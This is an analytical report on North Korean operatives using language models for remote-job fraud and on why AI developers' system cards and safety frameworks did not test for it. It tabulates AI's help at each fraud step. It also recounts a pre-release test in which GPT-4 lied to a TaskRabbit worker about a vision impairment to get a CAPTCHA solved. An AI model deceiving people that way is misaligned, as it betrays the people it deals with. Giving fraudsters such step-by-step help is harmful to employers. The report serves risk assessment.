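The tasks that AI speeds up least limit how many jobs one operative can hold. Suppose an operative spends 60% of the working week on programming and the rest on meetings, interviews and managing the deception. If a language model halves the programming time, the same job takes 70% of a week, so the operative could hold about 1.4 such jobs. Even if the model did all the programming instantly, the other 40% would remain, and the operative could hold at most 2.5 jobs. These proportions are invented, but Recorded Future's videos show the limit in practice, when an interview for one persona clashes with a meeting for another.

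A team can get around the limit by using more people. For example, one person could attend meetings for several personas while a model and one good programmer produced the code. The extra revenue would come from the people and the model together, so it would be hard to say how much was due to AI.

### Hiring people instead

For most steps of this fraud, the best alternative to using a language model is paying a person to do the work. The FBI's October 2026 notice describes dozens of teams that hire Americans and others for a growing range of tasks. Freelancers in South Asia and West Africa fill in applications, do programming assignments, and now also attend job interviews in the operatives' place.

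The FBI says operatives increasingly use paid helpers because employers have become better at detection, law enforcement has disrupted teams, and the operatives want to hold more jobs at the same time. Language models would probably help mainly with the last of these, by letting each operative hold more jobs. An increase in jobs per operative could therefore come from language models, paid helpers, or both.

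Teams were hiring more people in 2026, even though language models could do far more programming than in 2024. If a model could fully replace a freelancer, we would expect teams to hire fewer freelancers for programming. Part of the explanation may be that a freelancer takes responsibility for a whole job, including questions that arrive in the middle of the night, while an operative who uses a model must still decide what to ask and check the output. Freelancers also bring faces, voices and genuine accounts that are years old. They use language models themselves, as the contractors in OpenAI's records did, so some of the benefit of AI may reach North Korea through cheaper or faster freelancers.

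Recruiting and managing collaborators takes up operatives' time. Security Alliance, a group that monitors operatives' online profiles, found that some handled technical tasks and also recruited new collaborators. It could not tell whether recruiting was a separate job within the teams or something ordinary operatives did on the side.

One of the jobs in the Florida case paid $120,000 a year. The FBI says only that freelancers receive a fraction of the salary, but if a freelancer got a quarter, the team would keep $90,000. If a language model could do the same work at negligible cost, the team would keep nearly the whole $120,000, a third more. If the freelancer got a tenth, the gain would be only about 11%. Either gain would help a manager meet a quota. But a team that could afford the freelancer could already do the job, so AI would raise its profit without giving it a new ability.

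AI helps more when a team cannot find or trust a good freelancer. By using a model, the team avoids sharing the salary with someone who might quit or report it to the police. A model is also available immediately when an interviewer asks an unexpected question, while a freelancer with the right knowledge may be asleep. No investigator has quantified these advantages.

### Uplift at each step

The case that AI added to the fraud is strongest for job applications. The operatives Nisos observed each sent an average of about 35 every working day. Tailoring a résumé to each advertisement by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken almost nine hours a day and left no time for interviews or work. The team could have paid freelancers to do it, but would have needed many of them.

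In the table below, "shown" means investigators saw operatives do much more with AI than the same people could have done by hand. "Likely" means investigators saw operatives use AI for the step and there is good reason to expect a gain over paying a person, but nobody has measured that gain. "Unknown" means the evidence is too limited or conflicting.

| Step | What AI contributes | The alternative | Uplift |
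|---|---|---|---|
| Building the persona | Life stories, work histories, altered photographs | Writing by hand, ordinary editing software | Likely, mainly in time |
| Applying | A résumé fitted to each advertisement | Freelancers who apply by hand | Shown for the number of applications, unknown for job offers |
| Interview: answers | Text to read aloud within seconds | Scripts, a colleague who types, an expert stand-in | Likely, most of all for operatives with weak English |
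| Interview: face and voice | A false face on live video | A person on camera | Unknown |
| Receiving the laptop | Advertisements that recruit hosts | Advertisements that operatives write themselves | Unknown, probably small, because a person must still take the parcel |
| Doing the work: code | Writing, explaining and repairing programs | The operative's own skill, colleagues, freelancers | Likely, and largest for weak programmers |
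| Doing the work: messages and meetings | Fluent replies, live translation | Online translation, a fluent speaker | Likely for messages, unknown for meetings |
| Collecting the pay | Little that investigators have described | Account holders, shell companies, brokers | Unknown |

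## What assessments before release listed and tested

By the time OpenAI reported on the employment fraud in February 2025, researchers had been publishing lists of ways to misuse AI for seven years. Whether they anticipated this one depends on what counts as anticipating it. None of the documents below describes North Koreans using a language model to get and keep remote jobs. Several name fraud or impersonation in general and leave the developer to ban it. Several measure how well a model handles job interviews or paid programming, but they do so to assess other risks.

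### Forecasts before GPT-4

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. Their general forecast fits this fraud well. They expected AI to expand existing threats by taking over work that had required human labour and expertise, so that more people could carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. They also thought it would help attackers stay anonymous. Their main example was spear phishing, which uses personalised messages to trick someone into giving up money or information. They suggested that attackers using AI might no longer need to speak their target's language. Operatives who read ChatGPT's answers aloud to an interviewer do something very similar.

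The specific scenarios Brundage and colleagues described were less close to the North Korean fraud. In one, chatbots win people's trust through long conversations and perhaps eventually pass for another person on a video call. In another, criminals automate tasks such as negotiating with ransomware victims. The attackers in these scenarios want somebody to click, pay or reveal a secret, whereas a North Korean operative wants to be paid every month for work the employer ordered. Brundage and colleagues wrote that people would "undoubtedly" invent malicious uses they had not foreseen. But this fraud already existed, and the US Treasury sanctioned firms over it seven months after their report appeared.

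OpenAI first looked for misuse of its own early models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which covers the staged release of GPT-2, reports that the company monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. The paper acknowledges that states are harder to observe, so for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth much investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models were much better than existing methods of generating text. This was a sensible view of the models of 2020, and the researchers expected more reliable models to attract more interest.

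The GPT-3 paper also lists possible misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to gain someone's trust. It gives these as examples of "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text". That phrase covers employment fraud, but it also covers nearly every other fraud, so it gives testers little guidance on what to test. The academic essays are the closest example to the IT worker fraud, because the text may be good and the deception is about who wrote it.

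*Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues, has a section on fraud, scams and manipulation. They called it an "anticipated risk" and wanted more analysis of how likely it was. In their example, someone asks a model to pose as a relative by email and extract bank details. They expected models to help scammers mainly by personalising messages and keeping the conversation going, since sending scam emails was already cheap. They also mentioned briefly that people might present a model's output as their own work, for example to cheat in an exam. This is closer to what the operatives did than the email example, because a technical interview is a kind of exam.

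Weidinger and colleagues discussed programming in a separate section, on code for cyberattacks and weapons. They saw that coding assistants could amplify a programmer's abilities, but they were concerned with harm from the code itself, and an operative mostly writes harmless code. The paper covers both deception and programming help, but not the use of a false identity to sell ordinary software work.

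### The experts who tested GPT-4

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the risks they looked for and the tests they ran. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 outside experts worked as "red teamers", trying to misuse the model as an attacker would. OpenAI chose the subjects to test based partly on risks seen in earlier models and partly on areas where its users were showing more interest. Fraud was not among the twelve areas of risk it listed, which ranged from hallucinations to economic impacts.

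Fraud comes up under other headings. One expert used GPT-4 to draft phishing emails to a company's employees. In an example of harmful content, an early version of the model answered a question about how to launder money without detection, and the released version refused. Help with writing and coding appears in the section on the economy, where OpenAI considered both job losses and benefits to workers, including "better matching of candidates to jobs".

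The weapons section also comes close to this risk, but it does not consider whether a language model could help a sanctioned state earn money for its weapons programmes. The experts asked whether GPT-4 could give people trying to build nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons information that they would otherwise struggle to find. OpenAI pointed out that such people also need controlled materials and laboratory equipment. The experts also found that GPT-4 could suggest companies that were more likely to violate American export restrictions.

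OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The fields it listed include chemistry, cybersecurity, economics, law and healthcare, but not recruitment or sanctions enforcement.

Two months after GPT-4's release, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed a list of dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list included impersonating a human effectively and a model earning its own money, for instance through crowdwork (small paid tasks found online). Because they were concerned with extreme harm, they left out many generally useful skills, such as understanding text, though they acknowledged that these could be relevant. Operatives mostly used the models for these generally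 useful skills.

### System cards from 2024 and 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI found the accounts it linked to the fraud. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers tested the model, on topics that included "fraudulent behavior and impersonation". This is the clearest mention of this general type of misuse in any of the system cards discussed here. OpenAI also noted that its usage policies prohibited intentionally deceiving or misleading others, so an operative who asked for a reference from an invented manager was breaking an existing rule.

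Among forms of impersonation, OpenAI gave most attention to voice copying. It limited GPT-4o to a few preset voices and built a detector that ends the conversation if the voice drifts too far from the chosen one. In internal tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation. These measures are a good defence against a criminal who wants to imitate the voice of a victim's relative, but they would not have hindered the operatives OpenAI reported on six months later, who, as far as the company could tell, had used the model for text.

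In February 2025, OpenAI published its first report on deceptive employment and its system card for GPT-4.5. In the card, dated 27 February, OpenAI (2025) described tests of whether the model would refuse requests for hateful content and illicit advice. The hardest prompts covered subjects such as extremism, political persuasion, self-harm and planning attacks. OpenAI also listed the activities it monitored after release, including influence operations and hacking by "high-priority adversaries". Employment fraud was not on these lists, although the company had just banned dozens of accounts for it. OpenAI may have seen it as a matter for its investigators rather than something to test in a new model.

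OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April (OpenAI, 2025), included refusal results for a category called "illicit/non-violent". o3 had a perfect score on the standard prompts and avoided unsafe answers 91% of the time on a harder set. These scores are of little use for judging the risk of this fraud, because operatives' requests seldom reveal a bad purpose.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess if they sign up to its safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, which does not cover deceiving a recruiter with a false résumé. Developers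 must also look for other risks that could affect society as a whole. These could include this fraud, but the code does not specifically identify it.

The table covers the passages in which each document lists misuse or reports tests:

| Document | Fraud | Impersonation | False job applicants | Sanctions evasion or North Korea | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Personalised scams | Yes, even on video | No | No | None, a forecast |
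| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | Phishing, fraudulent essays | Only as pretexting | No | State-backed groups in general | None, but OpenAI watched forums and consulted analysts |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None, a list of risks |
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Phishing, money laundering | Only by the model itself | No | Export restrictions on weapons materials | Phishing emails |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | No | No | None, a proposal |
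| GPT-4o system card, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Copying of voices |
| GPT-4.5 system card, 2025 | Only as illicit advice | No | No | No | Refusals |
| o3 and o4-mini system card, 2025 | Only as illicit requests | No | No | No | Refusals |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No | No | No | No | None, developers choose the tests |

Every entry in the column for false job applicants is "no", which supports the claim that assessors did not target this fraud. However, all the system cards in the table are OpenAI's. Anthropic or Google may have tested Claude or Gemini for it, and any developer may have an unpublished threat model that covers it. The table also stops in 2025, so it cannot show whether developers added the fraud to their assessments in 2026.

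Assessors still tend to describe risks in general terms. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a method for testing dangerous capabilities, notes that several well-known frameworks "describe risk generically", and it defines one specific adversary for its own measurements. It also criticises existing tests for producing separate results that nobody can combine into a single profile. That weakness matters for this fraud because an operative needs passable English, decent code and a consistent life story all at once, and none of these would look alarming if tested separately.

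### Job interviews and paid work as tests

OpenAI tested whether its models could pass a job interview, using questions from its own interviews for research engineers. The company wanted to know whether a model could automate AI research, which might let AI speed up its own development.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 95% of the coding questions, counting a question as solved if any one of 100 attempts was correct. On multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI took the most common answer from 32 attempts, GPT-4o scored 61%.

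The number of attempts matters a great deal for an operative. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) indicates that the interview questions came with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code works. Someone with a take-home coding test could generate answers until one passed, but could not try a hundred answers during a live interview. The 95% is therefore better evidence about take-home tests than about live interviews. GPT-4o solved only 19% of tasks that involved fixing real faults in existing software, where it had one attempt and could not see the unit tests.

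These results suggest that, in August 2024, a model was better at helping a fraudulent applicant pass a coding test than at doing the job unaided afterwards. OpenAI had no reason to draw that conclusion because it was assessing what GPT-4o could do by itself. It gave the model its lowest risk rating for autonomy.

OpenAI and its partners also tested whether a model could make money. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, connected the model to a simple program that let it act on a computer. The researchers tested whether it could start with a little money, earn more, and set up copies of itself. In one task, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision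 impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

Operatives similarly pay a person to do what their software cannot, and give a false reason for needing help. The researchers saw that GPT-4 could supply such a reason, but in their scenario the model was the one deceiving people. They concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. That was reassuring about a model acting alone, but had little bearing on a human fraudster who already had money, colleagues and a plan, and only needed help with the wording.

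OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a task it described as "simple software engineering in service of fraud", in which the model had to build a program that relays requests to OpenAI's own systems. The task was part of a set that tested whether a model could escape its developer's control and obtain resources. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but failed the full tasks in all 100 trials. Although the task involved fraud, OpenAI was again studying what the model might do for itself rather than how people might misuse it.

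The closest test to an operative's daily work is *SWE-Lancer*, which OpenAI published in February 2025. It uses more than 1,400 real programming jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. In some jobs the model has to fix a fault or add a feature, and in others it acts as a manager and chooses the best of several proposals. Its score is the total price of the jobs it gets right. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about $400,000.

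In its system cards, OpenAI used the freelance jobs to test model autonomy. In the same month that it reported on people using ChatGPT to get and do programming jobs under false names, it published a dollar estimate of how much freelance programming a model could do. The estimate leaves out getting hired, attending meetings and maintaining a false identity, but it would have been a good starting point for assessing how much a model could help with the rest of the job.

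By August 2025, OpenAI was using software engineering tests to judge whether a model could improve AI itself. It found that its gpt-oss models did not show improved performance on the relevant tasks. That result can be reassuring about the risk of AI improving itself, but it may not show whether the models would help with fraud. Anyone can download them and run them privately, so they may still be very useful to an operative who wants to hide his conversations from AI developers.

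### Why tests of AI alone can mislead

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, is a broader test of paid work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in areas such as design, video and architecture as well as software, and people compare each result with a professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. In the first tests, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

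That is more than a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months. It doesn't measure how much more useful AI became to operatives, because the agent in the index works alone and has to get the whole project right, while an operative can use the good parts of a model's work and fix or replace the rest.

Suppose a project has five parts and a model gets each one right half the time. If the parts are independent, the model will complete the whole project only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but it will still save a competent person half the work. If the model improves to 84% on each part, it will complete about 42% of projects alone, and the person's share of the work will fall from half to about a sixth. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can score near zero on completing whole projects and still save a person much of the work.

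When the best agent scored 2.5%, Anthropic had already described operatives who used Claude for most kinds of programming and appeared to be holding down jobs. An assessor could correctly conclude from the low score that AI could not yet do remote work alone, but would have been wrong to conclude that it could not help these operatives do it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes another measure with the same limitation. It estimates the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. According to OpenAI's system cards, the estimate was around 30 minutes for GPT-4.5 and about an hour and a half for o3. Neither model could be trusted to complete a week's assignment alone, but an operative can divide it into half-hour pieces and check each one.

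The high score in November 2026 suggests that one person could now hand over many complete projects, which would make it easier to hold several jobs. But the projects in the index have a clear end and no daily meetings, unlike most of the salaried jobs in the court cases. Clients can also buy the same AI help directly, so they may pay both honest and fraudulent freelancers less for such projects. To measure uplift for this fraud, assessors would need to compare people doing a remote job with and without a model, which the index does not do.

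### What the US government had published by mid-2022

The information needed for a threat model was available outside the AI industry. On 16 May 2022, the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI published guidance on North Korean IT workers that covers the actor, most of the steps in the fraud and the result.

Even this was not new, as an annex traced the subject through reports by the UN Panel of Experts, which first described the workers in 2019. The panel later found hundreds of them in China using freelance-platform accounts that belonged to people from other countries. The agencies also listed the kinds of software the workers built, including AI-related applications and facial recognition programs. It would have been reasonable to expect people with that experience to try new AI tools early.

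The agencies advised companies to interview freelancers on video to verify their identities. Six weeks later, on 28 June, the FBI issued its warning about deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs, including programming. Some of the jobs gave access to customers' personal information, financial data or company databases. The FBI did not name North Korea, and the complaints concerned altered voices and video, not text. But together, the two warnings described the fraud and showed that applicants for similar jobs had begun to use AI.

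OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting its outside experts that month, so both warnings were public before the experts began. An assessor would only have had to work out how a language model could help with the fraud. The guidance made that fairly easy, since it described operatives writing false work histories, reusing templates for their bids and preferring text chat. All of these involve writing, which GPT-4 did better than any earlier OpenAI model.

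This is easy to say in hindsight. The warnings were for employers, freelance platforms and payment companies, not AI developers, and did not mention language models. The FBI issues warnings about many kinds of fraud, and in the summer of 2022 nothing suggested that this one was the most likely to benefit from GPT-4. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so assessors also knew much less about how ordinary people would use such a model.

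These excuses are weaker for later models, because by then there was evidence that operatives were using AI. The FBI has published advisories on these workers since 2022, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the July 2026 alert. By May 2024, three months before OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, the FBI had seen facilitators helping operatives pay for AI models.

### How far "unanticipated" is accurate

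None of the documents in the table describes people using a language model to get and do legitimate work under a false identity, whether for North Korea or anyone else. "Unanticipated" is therefore accurate for this exact scenario, but the claim should be limited to published assessments, and the evidence for it is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic or Google.

Researchers had already identified the general type of misuse, naming impersonation by 2018 and fraud by 2021, and OpenAI's rules against deception covered much of what the operatives did. That was not much preparation, though, because a rule that lets a developer close an account for deception does not show testers that they should examine a résumé, an interview answer and a repaired web page together.

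The word is also misleading if it suggests that the models' abilities were a surprise. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on interview questions and had put a dollar value on models' freelance programming. But it had not published an estimate of how much those abilities would help someone lying about their identity.

By February 2025, OpenAI had described the fraud in more detail than most forecasts could have provided. If developers left it out of later assessments, they had already seen it happen, so a failure to anticipate it doesn't explain the omission. The explanation has to be sought in how they decide which risks to test.

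## Why scenario selection passed over this fraud

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety frameworks that set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model passes a threshold. All three reserve their most demanding tests for a few possible catastrophes and leave other misuse to their usage policies and the staff who investigate accounts. The employment fraud falls into the second group, mainly because it does too little damage to count as a catastrophe.

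The frameworks came too late to explain the earliest omissions. OpenAI's outside experts started testing GPT-4 in August 2022, but Anthropic didn't publish its first framework until September 2023, and Google published its first in May 2024. The frameworks are better evidence about later models, which the companies assessed after signs had emerged that operatives were using AI.

### OpenAI's five criteria

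OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories" of ability that the company measures before major releases: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced this version, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and it applied the framework to a new model that August.

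An ability belongs in a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How the employment fraud does |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm | The path to wages is clear, but the path to severe harm runs through North Korea's weapons |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Possible for interviews and programming, not for weapons |
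| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Far too small in money, arguable through weapons |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with tools from about 2021 | The fraud is older, though the number of applications may be new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt immediately, or impossible to remedy in practice | Losses build up over months, and an employer can stop them |

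The fraud comes closest to meeting the measurability criterion. OpenAI could have given its existing interview questions and set of priced freelance jobs to people working with a model. But the test has to track the severe harm itself, and nobody can work out the effect on missile production from a programming score.

An old crime can count as "net new" if AI lets the same actor commit it on a new scale or at a new cost. The operatives Nisos observed sent far more applications than they could have written by hand, but the harm comes from the jobs, and very few applications led to offers. No revenue estimate shows operatives earning more than they could have in 2021, so the fraud probably fails this criterion too.

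OpenAI does track whether AI increases the scale of existing crimes in cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, and OpenAI lists a larger volume of existing attacks among its concerns. Anthropic argued that language models had removed a similar bottleneck in the employment fraud, the limit set by North Korea's elite universities. If Anthropic is right, the two cases differ mainly in how much damage OpenAI expects from each.

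A risk must meet all five criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only threats that are already named and measurable. That is a reasonable worry about dangers nobody has thought of, but this fraud had a name and a published description by April 2025. The framework would have excluded it even without the requirement to measure, because it would still have failed the severity criterion.

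The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). Persuasion was probably the old category closest to deceiving a recruiter. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that it would handle them through rules for users and misuse investigations. It described those investigations with a link to its February 2025 misuse report, which contains its first account of the employment fraud. OpenAI therefore knew about the fraud when it set the criteria, and it already had a team dealing with it.

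### The severity calculation

Estimates of the fraud's revenue range from $350 million to $800 million a year. The threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $100 billion, which the fraud would take 125 years to reach at the highest estimate and about 286 years at the lowest.

The 125-year estimate counts all of the fraud's revenue, but the test is meant to capture only what AI adds. If language models had raised annual revenue by 20%, to $800 million, they would account for $133 million a year, which would take 750 years to reach $100 billion. The 20% is invented, but any realistic share would give a figure longer than 125 years.

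The calculation also treats the operatives' revenue as damage, which can overstate or understate the harm. An employer who pays $120,000 for a year's programming and receives working software has lost much less than $120,000. But cleaning up afterward can cost an employer more than the wages did, and some operatives also steal. No plausible correction for this changes the result, since even if the true damage were twice the revenue, or $1.6 billion a year, the fraud would still need more than 60 years.

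The fraud might meet OpenAI's definition because it helps to fund North Korea's weapons programmes, and a single nuclear weapon could kill far more than the "thousands" in that definition. To count those deaths, an assessor would have to estimate how much the extra money raises the chance of an attack. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths if the income that AI adds raises the chance of an attack by one in a thousand, but only one death if it raises the chance by one in a million. There is no good basis for choosing between these figures. North Korea has other income, and when money is short it might fund its weapons first and cut something else.

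Assessors do sometimes count this kind of indirect harm. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges sabotage by AI systems partly by how much it would raise the odds of a later catastrophe. If sabotage made the catastrophe 50% more likely, Anthropic would treat the expected harm as about half that of the catastrophe itself. The same method would work for money that funds weapons. But Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the odds by about 50% or more, and the extra wages from AI seem unlikely to raise the risk of nuclear war that much.

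OpenAI also lists risks that it is researching but not yet tracking, including a model's ability to "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" undetected. Read literally, this could include helping a weapons programme earn money under false names. But OpenAI's explanation is about classified information, fissile material and specialised equipment, and does not mention how a programme is funded.

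OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower bar. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses, but the losses must come "from a single incident". The high estimate of the fraud's revenue is 80% of $1 billion, and a year's clean-up costs could take the total past that sum, but the total is spread across many incidents. The Californian software company in the Massachusetts case lost about $481,000 in wages and clean-up costs, so it would take nearly 2,100 such cases to reach $1 billion. Even the $62.5 million theft from Munchables was a sixteenth of the required amount.

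The governance framework's loss-of-control category includes conduct by an AI system that would be theft or extortion if a human did it. The category is about models that act on their own, so it does not cover a person who steals with a model's help.

### How Anthropic and Google choose

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 is even narrower. It concerns the worst harms advanced AI might cause, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and research on social impacts.

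In the February report, the company explains why it chose these risks. It looks for risks that combine high damage with high likelihood, and in which AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It also checks each scenario against history and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or have done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others and whether a threat would give early warning.

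Some of these points favor testing for the fraud. It is already happening, and it has a long, well-documented history. But it ranks low on damage, and AI's share of that damage is uncertain. Early warning also counts against testing for it, because Anthropic wants to concentrate on prevention where warning signs are hard to get, and employment fraud gives plenty of them. A developer that misses one operative this month can look for others next month, whereas a successful biological attack might come with no warning.

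In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. If cyberattacks are left out for that reason, a fraud that mostly produces wages and ordinary software was unlikely to be included.

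Google covers more kinds of misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes domains for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. Google chooses these domains using its own lists of risks, its own experts and outside research. For each domain, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, describes this as addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

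Google's threshold for the manipulation domain is a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they interact with it. The harm must also be on a severe scale. An operative's lies to a recruiter do not clearly fit, because the recruiter interacts with the operative or a stand-in, who may be reading the model's words aloud, rather than with the model itself.

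In April 2026, Google added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. The fraud might belong at a level like this, but so far Google has applied it only to weapons of mass destruction and to AI research and misalignment. Google may extend it to other risks later.

Google also says it tries to learn from what happens after release, particularly from incidents related to its chosen domains. This helps it improve its existing tests. An incident outside those domains is less likely to lead to a new test unless somebody first argues for a new domain. Google says it keeps looking for more domains, but does not explain how much evidence of actual misuse it would need to add one.

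### An earlier case of unexpected misuse

OpenAI had already found that users misused its models in ways it had not expected. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) looks back on almost two years of selling access to GPT-3 and related models. The company had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or other group spreads misleading political content. It had also prepared for people using its programming model, Codex, to write malware.

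OpenAI had since stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and others were more common than it had expected. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

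OpenAI limited the length of what GPT-3 could produce because earlier influence operations had paid people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be more dangerous than long articles.

The retrospective's first author, Miles Brundage, had also led the 2018 forecast of malicious uses, so the people who were surprised were among those who had thought about misuse the longest. They asked what kinds of incident they might still be failing to anticipate, ten weeks before the American guidance on North Korean IT workers came out.

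As with the employment fraud, OpenAI had prepared for politically dramatic misuse and then found people using its models for routine commercial deception. But OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse, and spam may be easier to catch than a careful influence operation. The misuse it found was not necessarily the most common, let alone the most harmful.

### Other explanations for the omission

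The way developers test refusals may partly explain why this fraud was passed over. These tests need a correct response for each prompt, and the correct response to a request for a better résumé is to help. A model that helped a North Korean operative in this way would get full marks. OpenAI complained in a footnote to its 2022 retrospective that existing safety tests tended to leave out "the specifics of use and context". The refusal scores in its 2025 system cards have much the same limitation.

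This explains little about OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. To assess help with biological weapons, the company tests a model on five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the biological agent, and also checks whether the model can order ingredients online. It could have tested a job application, an interview and a month's work together in the same way. Each request is harmless on its own, but an assessor with the right scenario could have put them in sequence.

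The choice of scenarios may instead reflect a habit of starting from dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's biological tests measure whether a model can supply sensitive information that a weapon maker lacks. An operative asking how to align a button on a web page needs no such information. An assessor would not find that request by listing dangerous facts, but might find it quickly by starting from a sanctioned government's need for dollars.

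The frameworks describe actors mostly by their skills and resources. OpenAI refers to novices with basic technical training, and Google to actors with low to medium resources. For one biological threat, Anthropic imagines a programme with "millions of dollars available" and recent PhD graduates to help. This scenario assumes the programme already has the money, which is what North Korea's operatives work to earn.

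OpenAI does set one threshold by how much a model helps with ordinary work. A model reaches "High" for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An operative would benefit from such an assistant too. So OpenAI had a way to think about help with routine programming, but applied it to its own staff because it was worried about the pace of AI research.

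A third possible reason is that the experts consulted came from the wrong fields. The fields OpenAI listed for its GPT-4 experts did not include recruitment or sanctions enforcement. In joint advice on releasing language models, OpenAI recommended that developers build diverse teams and "solicit broad input". That advice concerned models that reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups, so a team could follow it without consulting a sanctions investigator.

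Under its current framework, OpenAI consults academics, independent specialists, an industry association, and the US government and its partners. The last group could include people who investigate North Korean operatives, but OpenAI does not name the agencies or say what it asks them. Anthropic's current framework says the company wants the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities. This is sensible for checking the tests Anthropic has chosen, but these reviewers may not know which frauds North Korea depends on.

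A lack of the right experts is a good explanation for 2022 but a poor one for 2025. By February 2025, OpenAI had investigators who could have described the fraud to the people preparing the next system card, and they may well have done so. If the fraud was still missing from the card, probably either someone judged that it did not belong there or nobody was responsible for passing such cases on.

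Steady losses may also attract less attention than a single disaster, and OpenAI's rules treat the two differently. A cyberattack that did $1 billion in damage in one day would reach the billion-dollar threshold in the governance framework, but a fraud that cost employers $100 million a year for ten years would not, unless someone counted ten years of separate jobs as one incident. Google similarly cites the slower pace of harm from manipulation as a reason not to require more expensive security.

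This is partly reasonable, because people can interrupt a slow loss halfway through, and by the third year they know much more about it than they did in the first. But the argument depends on somebody stepping in. The monitoring team's estimate for 2024 was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, six years after the US Treasury first sanctioned companies over these workers.

The severity threshold, which the developers state openly, is enough to explain the omission for models released from 2025 on. The other explanations are more useful for the earlier period, when OpenAI had not published such criteria and its testers chose subjects partly based on what they already knew.

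### The case for narrow testing

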